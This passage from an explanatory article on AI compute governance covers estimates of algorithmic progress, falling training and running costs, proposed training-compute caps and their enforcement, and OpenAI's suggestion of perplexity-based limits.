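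A recent experiment gives a lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of 44x in six years, or about 1.9x a year.

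It is unclear how well this carries over to the frontier, because Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26, and only public recipes and data. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. But they also argue that better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, since training at that scale used to become unstable or run out of memory. Experiments with small models cannot measure that benefit.

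Individual developers can also be far ahead of the average. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's $0.5 million run, mentioned above, matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with downloadable weights, using about 50 times less compute. At 3x a year, a 50-fold reduction would take about three and a half years. Magic compared pretrained models, though, and much of what a finished model can do comes from later training.

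In November 2026, OpenAI published data that might show whether progress is speeding up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. Two days later, the AI evaluation organisation METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data for the 13 models. It found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

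This change is striking because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. But loss falls with more compute as well as with better algorithms, and outsiders don't know how much compute went into these models, so the change doesn't mean that algorithmic progress became seven times faster.

OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. The data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that the improvement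 began with GPT-5.3. If gw is right, the fast months include progress delayed from the slow years, so neither period's slope is a good guide to the long-run rate.

The measurement may also have problems. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the company did not correct for that, the newer models had to predict longer tokens, which is harder, so the earlier progress would look smaller than it was. But the change came well before 2026, so it could not have caused the later drop.

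Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's loss curve, notes. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly changed. For now, 3x a year remains a reasonable central estimate for algorithmic progress, though the true rate could be much higher or lower.

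To find how fast a fixed ability gets cheaper to train, multiply this by the improvement in chips: 3 × 1.49 ≈ 4.5x a year. That is a tenfold fall in about 18 months, compared with almost six years for a fixed number of FLOP. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the example continues like this:

| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP needed for the same ability | Cost of the same ability |
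|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | $94 million | 3.3 × 10^25 | $31 million |
| 2 | $63 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7 million |
| 3 | $42 million | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |

After a little over two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The last column depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The cost after three years would be about $5 million at 2x a year and about $200,000 at 6x. Advocates and critics of a cap disagree about what such a decline would mean for it.

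### Training costs and running costs

A much larger figure describes the fall in the cost of running a model, for example to answer benchmark questions, rather than training it. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or around 13x a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the same kind of cost fell 5x to 10x a year.

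Running costs can fall even when training compute doesn't. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, but the compute a finished model uses per token depends only on the number of parameters. A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the training data uses the same training compute, but the model costs half as much to run. Patel and Han write that frontier models train on up to 100 times more data than would be optimal for training alone, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Applied to training, the 13x figure would cut the cost of the $140 million model to about $64,000 in three years, while the estimates for chips and algorithms give $1.6 million.

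## How advocates and critics of particular caps use the figures

The EU and California let developers train models above their reporting thresholds but require extra work, which officials must check, so the count of those models measures workload. Thirty models above 10^26 FLOP, for example, would be a manageable caseload for a regulator. A cap at that level would have prohibited training any of them. The number of existing models above a proposed cap therefore shows how much current practice it would forbid, and a projection shows how much growth it would prevent.

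### The proposed caps

The lowest proposed cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Its Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need inspectors' approval and could use only methods on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, they could train freely. People could keep using existing models above the cap, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

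The draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers does not let a developer perform more operations under the cap. Epoch AI also counts 8-bit operations in full, so its estimates are a fair guide to what this cap would cover.

Scher and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to plot the training compute of notable recent models against their two levels, 10^22 and 10^24. Some models that were near the frontier in 2025 are just above the upper level, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues write that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. They give no source, but the estimate is plausible because Epoch AI's lists at about that time had 33 models above 10^25 and at least 324 above 10^23.

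MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of threshold. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but developers only learn that after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws don't provide the answer, because they predict how well a model predicts text, and that would still have to be connected to real abilities. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

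MIRI adds that current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies say they can't rule out that their models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake. It also expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and better algorithms would make a 10^24 run more powerful in that time.

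MIRI gave little weight to one argument for a higher cap, that a 10^26 run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 run on 1,000. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that policymakers might dismiss a cap so far below the EU's and California's thresholds. The reader also suspected that lawmakers had chosen those thresholds for political feasibility. MIRI replied that it had focused on safety instead.

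Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. The treaty required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. It shows that states sometimes accept such limits, though warships are much easier to count than training runs.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop large training runs. It mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example from regulatory proposals, and describes it as an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) instead lists it as a strict limit, which may be what the team had in mind, since Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers. The 2025 paper cites Epoch AI for the growth of training compute, 1.5 billion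 times in fourteen years or about 4.5x a year, but does not use its model counts.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, reporting from 10^25 FLOP, and a separate limit on how fast a model may run. He chose 10^27 because it was more than any developer had used by March 2025, and he doesn't base his argument on counts of models. The cap is meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre doubts that a compute limit could prevent human-level AI unless it were quite low, so he would control weaker systems through liability and licensing.

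Aguirre also counts more compute than Epoch AI does. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, he adds the larger model's training compute to the small model's total. Some models that Epoch AI places below 10^27 could therefore exceed his cap.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the same two levels, 10^27 and 10^25, for *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025). According to Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* would put all frontier development under a single international body.

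| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Oversight from | Known models above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 50–100 (mid-2025) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example | – | 33 (mid-2025) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | none |

The last column can change quickly. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about half of 10^27 FLOP, so a cap at 10^27 would forbid no known model today. In Epoch AI's median scenario, more than 100 notable models pass that threshold by the start of 2030, and the cap would by then forbid a large part of what developers would otherwise build.

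### Rising counts and the case for a higher threshold

Epoch AI concludes from its projections that regulators who use a fixed threshold must either cope with many more models or raise the threshold over time. It thinks a 10^26 threshold could become hard to operate within a few years.

This is broadly right for a reporting rule, but the cumulative count overstates the problem because most of a regulator's work comes from new models. The median scenario implies about 20 new notable models above 10^26 in 2026, 50 in 2027 and an average of 78 a year in 2028 and 2029. A well-staffed office could probably handle that, especially if a few companies train most of the models and use similar safety procedures for each. But the projections leave out models that aren't notable, which a regulator would also have to deal with.

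Raising the EU's threshold would be fairly easy legally. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can do it through a delegated act, which doesn't need the full approval of the European Parliament. A threshold tied to the largest run, an alternative Kumar and Manning considered, would avoid repeated revisions and keep the number of models covered roughly steady. However, a model doesn't become safer because someone has trained a bigger one. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP needed a safety evaluation in 2024, an equally capable model needs one in 2027, unless society has become better at handling such models in the meantime.

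The conclusion doesn't apply to a cap, because Epoch AI's projections assume that nobody stops the growth, and a cap is meant to stop it. If 235 notable models would otherwise pass 10^26 by 2030, a cap at that level would restrict developers a great deal, but this is no reason to think the level is wrong.

### Better algorithms and the case for a lower cap

Algorithmic progress, by contrast, is a reason to lower a cap over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), most of them at Epoch AI, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to hold models to the same level of ability. At the slower rate of 1.9x a year that Patel and Han measured in small models, the cap would have to fall that far in about seven years.

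The two arguments would move the EU's threshold of 10^25 in opposite directions. To keep pace with the largest training runs, it would have to rise about 5x a year, reaching 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. To keep covering the same level of ability, it would have to fall by a factor of 3 each year, reaching about 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period. Both results follow from Epoch AI's figures, but they differ by a factor of more than 200. Which one is appropriate depends on whether the rule is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or a fixed level of ability.

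All the proposals allow for revision. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove that their systems were safe. He concedes that a compute limit would soon stop being useful if the most capable systems gained efficiency at 2.5x a year, as image recognition once did.

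Scher and colleagues doubt that lowering the cap would be enough. Their draft also requires owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, in a monitored facility. If this limit also had to fall 3x a year, it would reach a single chip in two and a half years, and eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by 7.2x, or nearly two years of average progress.

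Some advocates of a cap also want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, and to have inspectors check that approved training runs use only listed methods. This is the most controversial part of their plan, and they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But it follows fairly directly from the figures, because without the ban their cap would keep allowing more capable models.

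A cap on training compute might slow algorithmic progress by itself. If better model designs matter mainly for very large runs, as Patel and Han argue, many of them would be of little use below 10^24 FLOP. But most of the gain Patel and Han measured came from better data, which a cap would do little to stop. Magic's unusually efficient run used only about a sixth of the compute that MIRI's cap allows. A cap of 10^24 FLOP without the research ban would therefore leave a lot of room for progress.

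### Cheaper training and enforcement

As training gets cheaper, more people can afford to break a cap. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, which many companies and any government can afford. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, ask how small a facility can become before inspectors can no longer enforce a limit. They attribute the problem to better algorithms, which mean the cap has to fall to keep covering dangerous abilities, and to better hardware, which fits the same compute into a smaller building.

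They divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring known facilities, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden facilities. Known facilities are manageable at any size, since inspectors can cut the power if all else fails. New chips are also fairly easy to track because very few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced chips, ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines needed to make them, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. Finding hidden facilities is the task most likely to fail.

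Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on chips and data centres to estimate how many AI chips could be hidden. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had located 15% in specific facilities and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and used only public sources, so the 15% does not measure how well a government could search.

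The size of a facility largely determines whether anyone would notice it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. With 1,000, it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. At 40% utilisation, these sizes correspond to the caps as follows:

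| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

To break a cap of 10^27 within a year, a developer would need a site that is very hard to hide. A cap of 10^25 is borderline, since 1,000 chips could break it in ten months. Breaking MIRI's cap takes only 100 chips over the same period, far too few for satellites to find, so MIRI can't rely on spotting large sites. Its plan requires governments to find every group of more than 16 chips, using sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, though MIRI concedes that groups of that size probably can't be monitored reliably.

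These limits are rough. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government that tries to conceal a site might hide 10,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out 100,000.

If governments track all new chips, the hidden stock can't grow after an agreement starts, so they only have to find the hidden chips once, at the start. Advocates therefore treat falling costs as a reason to act soon. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to find. Aguirre expects caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade but thinks they would still provide valuable time.

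Another reader of MIRI's post pointed out a limit to that answer. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to build a superintelligence, one H100 could do it in just over a day, and no inspection system could prevent that. A cap can work only if dangerous abilities need far more compute than 10^20 FLOP, and nobody knows whether they do.

### Compute as a measure of risk

Some critics object to compute thresholds at any level, for reasons that don't depend on how many models pass them. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older large ones, and developers can improve a model after its main training run or by letting it use more compute when it answers. Hooker concluded that thresholds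 like those in the EU and the US would probably fail to reduce risk.

Later evidence supports part of this argument. Some Claude models, for example, outperformed Grok-3 with far less compute. Narrow systems are an even clearer case. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That would be roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, far below even MIRI's monitoring level. Aguirre welcomes this because a cap would not restrict such useful tools. But a narrow model that is expert in virology could use just as little compute, and he would regulate it more strictly regardless.

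Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same position and adds that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. This is a good defence of a reporting rule, because the developer of a harmless model that the filter selects loses some time on an evaluation, and regulators can still examine dangerous models below the threshold on other grounds.

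It is a weaker defence of a cap, because a harmless model above the cap never gets trained, so nobody can examine it. MIRI and Al Ramiah and colleagues argue instead that compute is one of the few things anyone can measure before training, and that tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. MIRI's general case for thresholds draws on *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben and colleagues, 2025), which Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla co-wrote. MIRI's treaty also allows exceptions above the cap, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology, which reduces the loss from forbidding harmless models. Whether the remaining loss is acceptable depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, which Epoch AI's figures don't measure.

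### Perplexity instead of compute

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, an article on The Next Web, they suggested using perplexity rather than compute, a measure of text prediction that OpenAI had published for its own models eight days earlier.

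Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would not need lowering each year as algorithms improve. A model that reached the same perplexity with a third of the compute would still hit the limit. Developers can also predict a large model's perplexity from small training runs, so they would have some warning before they reached the limit.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later, offering to collaborate but arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity leaves out. A compute cap would also count reinforcement learning if it covered all stages of training, as Aguirre's does. When MIRI chose its cap, it had raised the related problem that a score for predicting text means little until someone connects it to what a model can do.

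Perplexity would also be harder for outsiders to check than training compute, which Epoch AI can estimate. Perplexity depends on the test text, and OpenAI tested on its own private code. The companies would have to agree on a common text, keep it out of their training data and let someone else run the test.
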